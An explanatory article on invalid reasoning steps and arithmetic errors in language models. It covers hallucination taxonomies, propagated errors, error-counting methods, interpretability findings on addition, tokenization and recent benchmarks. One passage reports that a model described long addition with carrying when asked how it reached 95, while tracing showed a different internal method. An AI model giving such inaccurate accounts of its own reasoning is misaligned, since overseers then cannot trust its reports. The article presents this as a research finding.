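# Faithfulness hallucination in large language models: invalid reasoning steps in simple calculations

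## Factuality, faithfulness and the invalid step

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Hallucination usually means output from such a model that reads well but is false, unsupported or inconsistent with what the user supplied. Familiar cases are false claims about the world, such as an invented court ruling, but the term also covers mistakes of reasoning. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school algebra. A user asks for a step-by-step solution of 2x + 3 = 11. The model subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 2x = 8. It then writes that it will divide both sides by 2, and gives x = 3.

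Nothing about history or geography could have helped here. The first step is correct, the plan for the second is correct, and the equation it needs stands on the line above. The second line simply does not follow from the first. The survey names no model as the source of the exchange, so the example illustrates a category and gives no evidence of how often any system slips in this way. (People slip too: the survey's running text gives the model's wrong answer as x = 4, which is the right one.)

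Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two families. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, or nobody can check it against them. Their examples are the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone and the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instruction, with the context the user supplied, or with the model's own earlier text. That gives three types:

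- Instruction inconsistency: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.
- Logical inconsistency: the steps of an argument contradict each other or the final answer, as in the algebra.

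The reply about Paris is true but still counts as a hallucination, because the user wanted a translation. A reader judges factuality by comparing the text with the world, and faithfulness by comparing it with other text. The conversation usually contains everything the reader needs to judge faithfulness.

### An unsettled classification

The split between factuality and faithfulness grew out of an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Before general-purpose assistants, most work on hallucination concerned systems built for one task, such as summarising an article or translating a sentence, that always had a source text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, sort errors by their relation to that source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola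 vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary says that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine but the article never mentions China. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true and sometimes add useful background.

In this older vocabulary, "faithfulness" is the opposite of hallucination, and how it relates to "factuality" depends on what an author counts as fact. Some earlier researchers treated the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words synonyms. Ji and colleagues use "factuality" only for knowledge of the world, and Huang and colleagues build on their scheme.

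In the older scheme, the algebra error would seem to be intrinsic, because x = 3 contradicts the source equation 2x + 3 = 11 (2·3 + 3 is 9). *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), which presents a system for detecting wrong steps in mathematical solutions, instead classes calculation errors like this one as extrinsic, along with factual errors and fabrications, on the ground that checking them requires an outside tool such as a calculator. It widens the intrinsic class to cover conflicts with anything the model has previously written, and places context, logical and instruction inconsistency there.

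Two of their examples show the difference between a calculation error and logical inconsistency. In the first, a model computes the perimeter of a rectangle 4 units long and 3 wide as 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 instead of 14, which Li and colleagues label a calculation error. In the second, a model gives a week as 7 days of 24 hours each, then multiplies 6 days by 24 hours to get 144. The multiplication is correct, but the 6 contradicts the 7 in the model's previous sentence, so they label this logical inconsistency. By these definitions, the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3 is a calculation error and therefore extrinsic, in the same class as an invented population figure for Atlantis. But in Huang and colleagues' survey, the same step is the standard example of logical inconsistency.

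Later taxonomies still disagree on where invalid reasoning belongs. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, agrees with Huang and colleagues and lists wrong arithmetic in a step-by-step solution as a logical inconsistency. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, distinguish eleven types. They put "flawed reasoning" and self-contradiction under faithfulness, but "factual inference error", which includes reversing causes and effects, under factuality. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, keep the two families but rename the third type of faithfulness hallucination "preceding generation inconsistency", a label that covers any conflict with earlier output, without reference to logic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats "reasoning hallucination" as a separate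 kind, defined as output that looks coherent but contains misapplied logic or unsupported inferences. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) adds a hybrid, a factual error caused by the reasoning, in which a model has learned a fact but misstates it partway through an argument because of the surrounding text.

This is partly a disagreement about terms, but the choice of label has two practical consequences, one of which concerns remedies. As Cossio points out, retrieval (fetching documents for the model to draw on) helps against factual errors, while internal contradictions may call for consistency checks or better reasoning. Retrieval won't correct the division of 8 by 2, but a calculator will, which gives Li and colleagues a reason for their grouping. A calculator would not help with the 6-day week, however, because it would confirm that 6 × 24 is 144.

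How wrong arithmetic is classified also affects error statistics. *HalluGuard* (2026) separates "data-driven" hallucinations, which are factual inaccuracies, from "reasoning-driven" ones, which are logical missteps. Among 1,985 wrong outputs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it counts 1,946 reasoning errors. On a benchmark of general instruction-following tasks, reasoning errors make up 88.9% of 3,499 errors. (The paper reports 19 factual errors on MATH-500, or 1.9%, but 19 of 1,985 is about 1%. One of the two figures must be wrong, though the share is small either way.) Reasoning errors account for nearly all the mathematics errors only if wrong arithmetic counts as faulty reasoning. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, an unknown number of the 1,946 would be classified as extrinsic instead.

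Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in practice in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They first labelled mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies separately, but merged the labels because the boundary was "quite thin" and models often confused the two. Merging them seems sensible for mathematics. For example, "8 ÷ 2 = 3" is false, and "x = 3" does not follow from "2x = 8", but these are two descriptions of the same mistake. Both descriptions fit the term *invalid step*, which means a step whose conclusion does not follow from the statements it relies on.

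### Valid steps and true statements

Suppose the model continues after x = 3 and writes "so 2x = 6". This line is false, because 2x is 8 in the original equation, but the inference is valid, because 2x = 6 follows from x = 3. Truth is a property of a single statement, while validity depends on whether a statement follows from the ones it is based on. The line x = 3 is an invalid step, and 2x = 6 is a *propagated error*, a false statement that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

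*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example in which three consecutive steps produce wrong results. The problem supplies the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the model copies the right-hand side as 3/5. The paper calls this step ungrounded because it misreports the given information. The model then multiplies out x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 and gets 5x = 9x − 20 instead of 5x = 9x − 21, which makes this step invalid. Finally, it correctly solves 5x = 9x − 20 to get x = 5, a value that reflects both earlier errors although the last step adds none. The copying error alone would have led to x = 21/4, and the solution of the original equation is x = 14.

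Identifying the faulty step requires specifying which earlier statements a step may rely on. You et al. start with a strict definition. They split a solution into base claims C₁, …, Cₙ, which the problem supplies, and derived claims Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ, which the model adds. The chain is "hard-sound" if each derived claim follows with certainty from all the claims before it. The algebra fails this test at x = 3. The definition gives little guidance after that line, because the text now contains both 2x = 8 and x = 3. These contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so any later line would pass. You et al. therefore remove failed claims from the premises available to later steps, which leaves 2x = 6 without support.

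Mukherjee and colleagues narrow the premises in another way. The premises of a step, in their definition, are the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. For "2x = 6" that set contains only "x = 3". Every step then falls into one of three classes:

- correct, if the step contains no error and its premises are correct;
- a native error, if the step itself contains a miscalculation or a logical fault;
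- an accumulation error, if the step is valid but at least one premise is wrong.

A native error corresponds closely to an invalid step, and an accumulation error is the same as a propagated error. The narrow premise set also addresses a weakness in the idea of logical inconsistency. A reader looking for contradictions between steps would flag the line 2x = 6 because it contradicts 2x = 8. But the contradiction shows only that an error occurred somewhere after 2x = 8, and the invalid step is actually the line between the two.

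An invalid step can also lead to a true statement. Li and colleagues give a model's solution to a problem about a rectangular solid whose edges are prime numbers and whose volume is 385. The edges must be 5, 7 and 11, and the surface area is 2(5)(7) + 2(7)(11) + 2(5)(11) = 70 + 154 + 110 = 334. The model writes 74 for the first product and gets a total of 338. It next rewrites the sum as 14·11 + 22·11 + 10·11, which comes to 506. It then concludes that the surface area is 334. This is correct, so a teacher marking only the final answer would give full credit, but it follows from neither of the previous two lines.

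A reasoning step can be invalid even if its conclusion is true. You et al. make the same point about ordinary statements. The statement "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" may not follow from what a story has said about Sarah, even though nothing in the story shows it to be false.

### How a model writes a step

The way a language model produces text helps explain why a true line can appear next to an unwarranted one. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. For each new token, the computer runs the network once, which is called a forward pass. The pass processes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers and produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A separate routine then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. The program adds the token to the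 text and starts the next pass.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In an invented example, the network gives the token "4" a probability of 95% after "x =" and the token "3" a probability of 5%. The sampling routine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. The wrong digit comes up 5% of the time at T = 1, about 19% at T = 2 and about 0.3% at T = 0.5. Huang and colleagues list high temperature among the causes of hallucination because it makes unlikely tokens more likely. Lowering the temperature reduces only the errors that come from the random draw. If the network gives "3" the highest probability, the lowest temperature setting will produce "3" every time.

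The number of layers is also fixed, so a hard multiplication gets no more layers per token than an easy one. But a model can write more tokens, which is the idea behind *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Once the model has written "2x = 8", later passes can read it, and the model no longer has to get from 2x + 3 = 11 to the value of x in one go. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering. The effect on hallucination in general depends on the rest of the training. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained both on example solutions and by reinforcement learning can hallucinate less, while training with only one of the two tends to increase hallucination.

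The model reads its own steps in the same way as it reads the user's question. You et al. write the process as Cₙ₊ₖ = LLM(C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), where each claim is the model's continuation of all the claims before it, whether the user or the model supplied them. Once "x = 3" is in the text, it serves as input for everything that follows, just as the original equation does. Nothing tests whether a step follows from the previous one before the next step begins, unless an engineer connects an outside program to do so. By contrast, a proof assistant such as Lean rejects any line of a formal proof that does not follow. A model can write "check: 2·3 = 6, not 8" and go back, and reasoning models often do something similar, but the same process generates the check, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

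Training adds a complication that Huang and colleagues call exposure bias. During most of its training, a model predicts the next token of existing documents, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. One wrong token can then lead to more, which Huang and colleagues compare to a snowball. Yang and colleagues call the same problem path dependence.

### Two senses of "faithful"

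So far "faithful" has described a relation between pieces of text. A second body of research uses the word to describe whether the steps a model writes reflect the computation that produced its answer. This is usually called reasoning faithfulness or chain-of-thought faithfulness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* covers hallucination and "CoT unfaithfulness", where internal computation and written steps diverge, under separate headings.

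Either failure can occur without the other. A model that has met the exercise 2x + 3 = 11 many times in training might simply recall the answer and write 2x = 8, then x = 4. Each line follows from the one before, so there is no faithfulness hallucination, but the lines did not produce the answer. Another model might work through the steps as it writes them and get the division wrong. Its x = 3 is a logical inconsistency, but the written steps are an accurate record of how it got there. A reader can find the division error by checking the working. The text doesn't show that the first model recalled its answer, so researchers have to test for this by changing the steps or the question, or by examining the network's internal activity.

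A "think–answer mismatch", in which the final output contradicts the reasoning before it, is a borderline case. The same survey lists it as a form of hallucination, and it fits that category because the contradiction is visible in the text. But the mismatch may also be a sign that the reasoning never determined the answer, which a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

### Three ways of counting errors

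Researchers measure reasoning errors by counting wrong final answers, wrong steps, or the first wrong step in each solution. The results can differ several-fold on the same set of solutions. In a hypothetical set of 100 ten-step solutions, 80 contain no mistake. In the other 20, step 6 is invalid, and steps 7 to 10 follow validly from it but are all false as a result.

| What the experimenter counts | Errors | Rate |
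|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 20 of 100 solutions | 20% |
| False steps, propagated errors included | 100 of 1,000 steps | 10% |
| Invalid steps only | 20 of 1,000 steps | 2% |
| First wrong steps, among steps with no earlier error | 20 of 920 steps | 2.2% |

Final answers are the easiest part of a solution to score, since a program can compare each with an answer key. Mukherjee and colleagues object that this neglects the reasoning in between. The solution to the surface-area problem, for example, contains a wrong product and a garbled sum but gets a perfect score. Final-answer accuracy also depends heavily on the number of steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and mistakes never cancel out, the chance of a wrong answer after n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. A model can therefore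 do well on short problems and badly on long ones with the same accuracy per step. Real models may not satisfy these assumptions, since they sometimes repair a mistake and sometimes compound it.

Counting steps requires a rule for propagated errors, and the rules vary. Mukherjee and colleagues report that earlier work mostly discarded everything after the first mistake. Their own method keeps the later steps under a separate label and averages within each solution first, so that one early mistake in a long solution does not dominate the count. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it merely restates the position reached so far, even after an earlier error. A step that uses the error to rule out an option or reach a conclusion counts as wrong and, where possible, is given the same error type as the original mistake. Under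 that rule, "so 2x = 6" would be correct or incorrect depending on what the model did with it.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) labels whether each step contains a hallucination and, separately, whether the chain up to that point is contaminated. It then discards any solution whose final contamination label does not match whether the final answer is correct, including solutions that reach a correct answer through a chain marked as contaminated. This keeps the labels consistent, but the remaining data cannot show how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

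Counting only the first wrong step in each solution avoids the problem of propagation, because every step before it is sound. The denominator should then be the number of steps the model attempted with no earlier mistake. In the invented example, that is ten for each of the eighty good solutions and six for each of the twenty bad ones, or 920 in all. This method leaves out later steps, including repairs and new mistakes, so it gives the error rate for the whole solution only if the model is equally reliable before and after a mistake.

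## Adding two numbers

To work out 36 + 59 by long addition, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also answers 95, but by a different method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for the model out of units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and checked such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

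At the equals sign, two sets of features work in parallel. One set approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other set tracks only last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the "6 plus 9" feature to an entry in a lookup table, since the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

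Together the two results give 95, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The rough estimate replaces the carried 1, so it has to be close, though not exact. With an estimate of 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low.

The same lookup feature is also active in text that contains no arithmetic exercise. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the map alone, because the change occurred in the original model. However, the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

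The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features behind the answer were the same as before, with no sign of this method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own way of calculating. Each step in the model's explanation is correct arithmetic and follows from the step before, so there is no logical inconsistency. The explanation is unfaithful only in the second sense, as a report of the computation. Longer chains of thought can be unfaithful in the same way.

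### Dials and rules of thumb

Other researchers have found a similar split between size and last digit. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, some parts of the network mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly determine properties that repeat as numbers increase, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked out how such a network might store a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside a model, a number is a long list of values, and they found that this formula fits the list well:

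helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's internal values. The first entry, a, grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair behaves like the hand of a dial that returns to its starting point after T steps. For the number 36, the ten-step hand is at 6 and the hundred-step hand is at 36. Adding 59 moves the ten-step hand nine steps, past 0 to 5, and the hundred-step hand to 95.

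In GPT-J, components in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn these into an answer. To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted the values the formula gives for the right one. This produced most of the effect of inserting the model's real values (the correct answer gained 7.21 on their scale, compared with 8.34). They could not find the exact operation that combines two dials into one, but they suspect the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

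The accuracy of these models was modest even on such small numbers. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". They used only numbers and results that fit in one token, which for Llama3-8B means 1,000 or less. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the right answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to calculate correctly. Nikankin and colleagues then disabled all the neurons for one heuristic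 at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. The model could still solve many of these problems, partly because several heuristics cover each one.

They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a lack of rules does not explain the failures. But the combined effect of those neurons in favour of the correct answer was slightly weaker.

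The two papers disagree about whether to call this an algorithm, but their accounts are close. Nikankin and colleagues accept periodic features as part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the dials may be one method among several. In both accounts, the network combines many approximate contributions to produce the answer, and no part of it adds column by column and carries.

This helps explain why a network can contain the right digit and still write the wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal values of Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. They used 800 sums, balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong. The probes recovered the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, and others predicted with similar accuracy whether the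 model would make a mistake. The probes do not seem to have done the addition themselves, because probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, but could read the answer reliably only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the network holds partial and noisy information about the answer and sometimes fails to use it. In word problems that needed only addition, they used the probes to flag doubtful steps and prompted the model again at those points. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct step wrong.

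### Writing the first digit first

The sums in these experiments had two or three digits. A longer sum takes several tokens, and the model writes the leading digits first, which is the wrong end for addition:

- 2745 + 3254 = 5999
- 2745 + 3255 = 6000

Changing the last digit of one number by 1 changes every digit of the answer. A person who adds from the right knows the carry by the time they reach the thousands column, but a model that writes only the answer has to choose 5 or 6 for that column before it has written anything about the others.

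Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models handle this with a shortcut. When writing a digit, the model checks only the next column to the right for a carry. If the two digits in that column add up to 8 or less, no carry is possible, and if they add up to 10 or more, a carry is certain. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if one comes in from the column further right, which the model ignores. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits 4 and 5 add up to 9, so a model using this shortcut would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

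Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 forces a guess, so the expected accuracy is (18 + ½)/19. Gemma-7B scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%. However, the calculation treats all 19 totals as equally likely, when 9 is the most common and comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With random digits, the shortcut would be right about 95% of the time, so the close agreement with the calculated figure is less impressive than it seems.

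Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, sorted by what happens in the tens column. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

| Tens digits | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
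| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, fail where the shortcut gives no answer, but they still do better than the 50% expected from guessing. This holds both with and without a carry, so always guessing the same way cannot explain it. Some information from the units column must be reaching the first digit.

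Llama-3-8B has no trouble here because it writes three digits as one token and produces the whole answer at once. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply, because larger tokens had moved the difficulty to the boundary between tokens. Adding more numbers also makes the carry harder to predict, because it can be 2 or more. Llama-3-8B got 99.2% of sums right with two three-digit numbers and 59.5% with four.

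Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that would explain the partial success. They studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and defined a quantity called the carry potential. It is the total of the column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part. For the thousands digit in the two sums above, the potentials are:

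- 2745 + 3254: 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the carry is 0
- 2745 + 3255: 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000, so the carry is 1

Wen and colleagues propose that the network holds a noisy estimate of this quantity and rounds it down. The noise can push the digit up or down by one when the true value is near a whole number, but has no effect when it is well away from one. The internal values of Qwen3-4B change smoothly with the potential, and its mistakes cluster in the gaps between one digit and the next. A noisy estimate would be right more than half the time even in the difficult cases, as Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were.

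Asking the model to write the answer backwards, with the units first, lowered accuracy in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for a model trained on example answers, and from 78.7% to 43.8% after further training on preferences between answers. Presumably models see few numbers written backwards, and this outweighs the advantage of the easier order.

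### Sums of up to a hundred digits

The models in these studies were small. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026), a Google study, tested much larger ones: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code, and Gemma 3 27B. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the study used 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, or 10,000 sums in total. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other wordings did not produce significantly better results. The marking was generous. A program removed commas and searched the reply for the run of digits closest to the correct sum, so a model that wrote the right answer among several wrong ones still got the point.

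Without code, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. At 20 digits, most models made a noticeable number of mistakes. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. A model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, partly by chance, because an accuracy based on 100 sums has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

Bie and colleagues then looked for patterns in the wrong answers and defined two main types.

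A misalignment error occurs when the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. An answer counts as misaligned if at least its first six digits match such a sum, with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

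A close carry error occurs when the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, counting any carry into the column. The test finds the first wrong digit from the left and checks whether it is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or one too low and that column totals 10. An answer to 2745 + 3254 that starts with 6 is a close carry error, and so is an answer to 2745 + 3255 that starts with 5. If wrong digits were random, only about 2% of them would meet this definition. The definition also fits the account that Wen and colleagues give, because a column total of 9 or 10 means a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

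| Model | Errors of these two types | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes and don't show how many it made. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Bie and colleagues also counted "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long. The remaining errors are unexplained.

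On numbers of 40 to 80 digits, a close carry error usually leaves only a few digits of the answer wrong. Misalignment makes many digits wrong because the model is adding the wrong pair of numbers, at least at the start. It resembles a copying error in a written solution, which later steps inherit, while a close carry error tends not to spread to other digits.

### Tokens of three digits

GPT-5 is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. This is one of the irregularities in the curves that chance does not explain, since the gap is larger than the standard error for long numbers. The likely reason is tokenization, the way in which a program cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The program for GPT-5 cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts what remains in a shorter group at the end:

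- 123456789 becomes 123, 456, 789
- 12345678 becomes 123, 456, 78

Every token has three digits in the first case, but the last token has only two in the second, so a digit's position within its token no longer has a consistent meaning. The 3 in "123" stands for millions in the first number and hundreds of thousands in the second. A person would face a similar problem reading twelve million written as "120 000 00".

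Bie and colleagues found the same cycle in how often GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the numbers. It does not appear in the two Gemini models or in Gemma 3 27B, which tokenize each digit separately. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for its two models. For Claude Opus 4.1, the researchers inferred the grouping from Anthropic's token-counting service, which counts one token for every three digits or part of three. The most common shift also matches the length of a full token, at three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place for the single-digit models.

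This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained GPT-5 with a different tokenizer. But Bie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse improved GPT-4's accuracy by using separators to make it group digits from the right. The models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because it is harder to track positions in a long row of single digits. Long tokens may reduce misalignment in general, and tokens of mixed length may cancel part of the benefit.

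### Whether close carries fail independently

About 20% of the columns in a random sum are close carries. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model gets all the other columns right and fails at each close carry independently with the same probability p. A sum with n close carries would then be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue more generally that errors in long generated text must compound.

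To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long, and excluded those in which the model had made any other kind of mistake. They then chose p for each model so that the formula gave the observed overall error rate. Because p was chosen this way, the match in overall rate is not evidence for the formula, so the test is where the first failure occurs. If the failures are independent, the probability that a model gets exactly i close carries right and then fails is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The first failure is then most likely at the first close carry and slightly less likely at each later one.

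The observed pattern for Gemma 3 27B closely follows this prediction. Other models fit it less well, and several fail less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in the columns still to come, because few remain at the right-hand end of a sum.

The result supports independence within a sum at one value of n, but does not show whether accuracy falls as (1 − p)ⁿ when n changes from 5 to 15 to 30. A single p may also be too simple. If Wen and colleagues are right about the noise, a carry potential of 0.999 is much riskier than one of 0.91, although both are close carries, and the fitted p would be an average over easy and hard cases.

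The prompt asked for just the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which can write a chain of thought that the user does not see. Bie and colleagues do not state how much reasoning effort they allowed or how many hidden tokens the models used. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 wrote its answers straight from left to right or first did a hidden long addition and made its mistakes there. The lookahead explanation applies directly only to the first case. In a hidden long addition from the right, the model would already have worked out each carry before using it, so a close carry should be no harder than any other.

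### Code, later models and exact methods

Running code removed most of the errors. When it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script that added the numbers exactly, and its accuracy stayed far above that of the other models. In its remaining mistakes, the model either did not use the tool or miscopied the script's correct sum into its answer. Miscopying is a context inconsistency rather than a calculation error, because the answer conflicts with text already in the conversation. It is easy to prevent by having a program pass the result directly to the user.

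Newer models do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (31 October 2026) reported a comparison on 220 problems, with 20 at each length. The problems included sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and some multiplications. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their mistakes were on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, where GPT-6.1 Sol failed on 3, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 and Gemini 4 Argon on 13.

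The two tests differ in more than the models. The allowance of 32,768 tokens left room for written working, which may account for an unknown part of the improvement. The allowance also mattered for the open-weight models in the comparison (those whose developers publish the network's numerical values, or weights). Five of them got between 149 and 199 right, and they failed mostly by running out of tokens on long problems. GPT-6.1 Sol made its three errors well within the limit, in complete answers that looked just like its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the form of the reply.

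Tests on random numbers can also miss rare failures. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that edited the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to make them add. In ten separate sessions, the edited models got every sum right at every length up to 30 digits, with 100 problems per length, although the agent could run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. The original 1.5B model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and so did a version trained in the ordinary way on the same practice material. So even a small network can add 30-digit numbers reliably without code or written working. According to the session reports, however, a run of 5 to 8 columns that each add up to 9 can still cause an error. Five such columns in a row occur at any given place in only 1 of 100,000 random sums, so a test with 3,000 problems will probably contain none.

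Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by changing the model's input. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B with a small trained addition to its weights. On its own, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved only 23 of the 220 problems. An ordinary program arranges the numbers in columns and gives the model three cells at a time, normally two digits and a carry. The model returns one digit, the next carry and the next operation, without access to its earlier steps. Addition produces only 242 possible inputs of this kind, so Mohsenvand could check them all. He proved that if the model is right on every one, it is right on sums of any length, provided the surrounding program works correctly. The system solved all 220 problems. It cannot misalign the numbers, because the program places the digits, and it does not need to predict carries, because it works from the right. The proof does not extend to a chain of thought, where each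 step has access to all the earlier ones. The number of possible inputs to a step is then unlimited, and Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can rule out an error in a longer sum.

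## Multiplying two numbers

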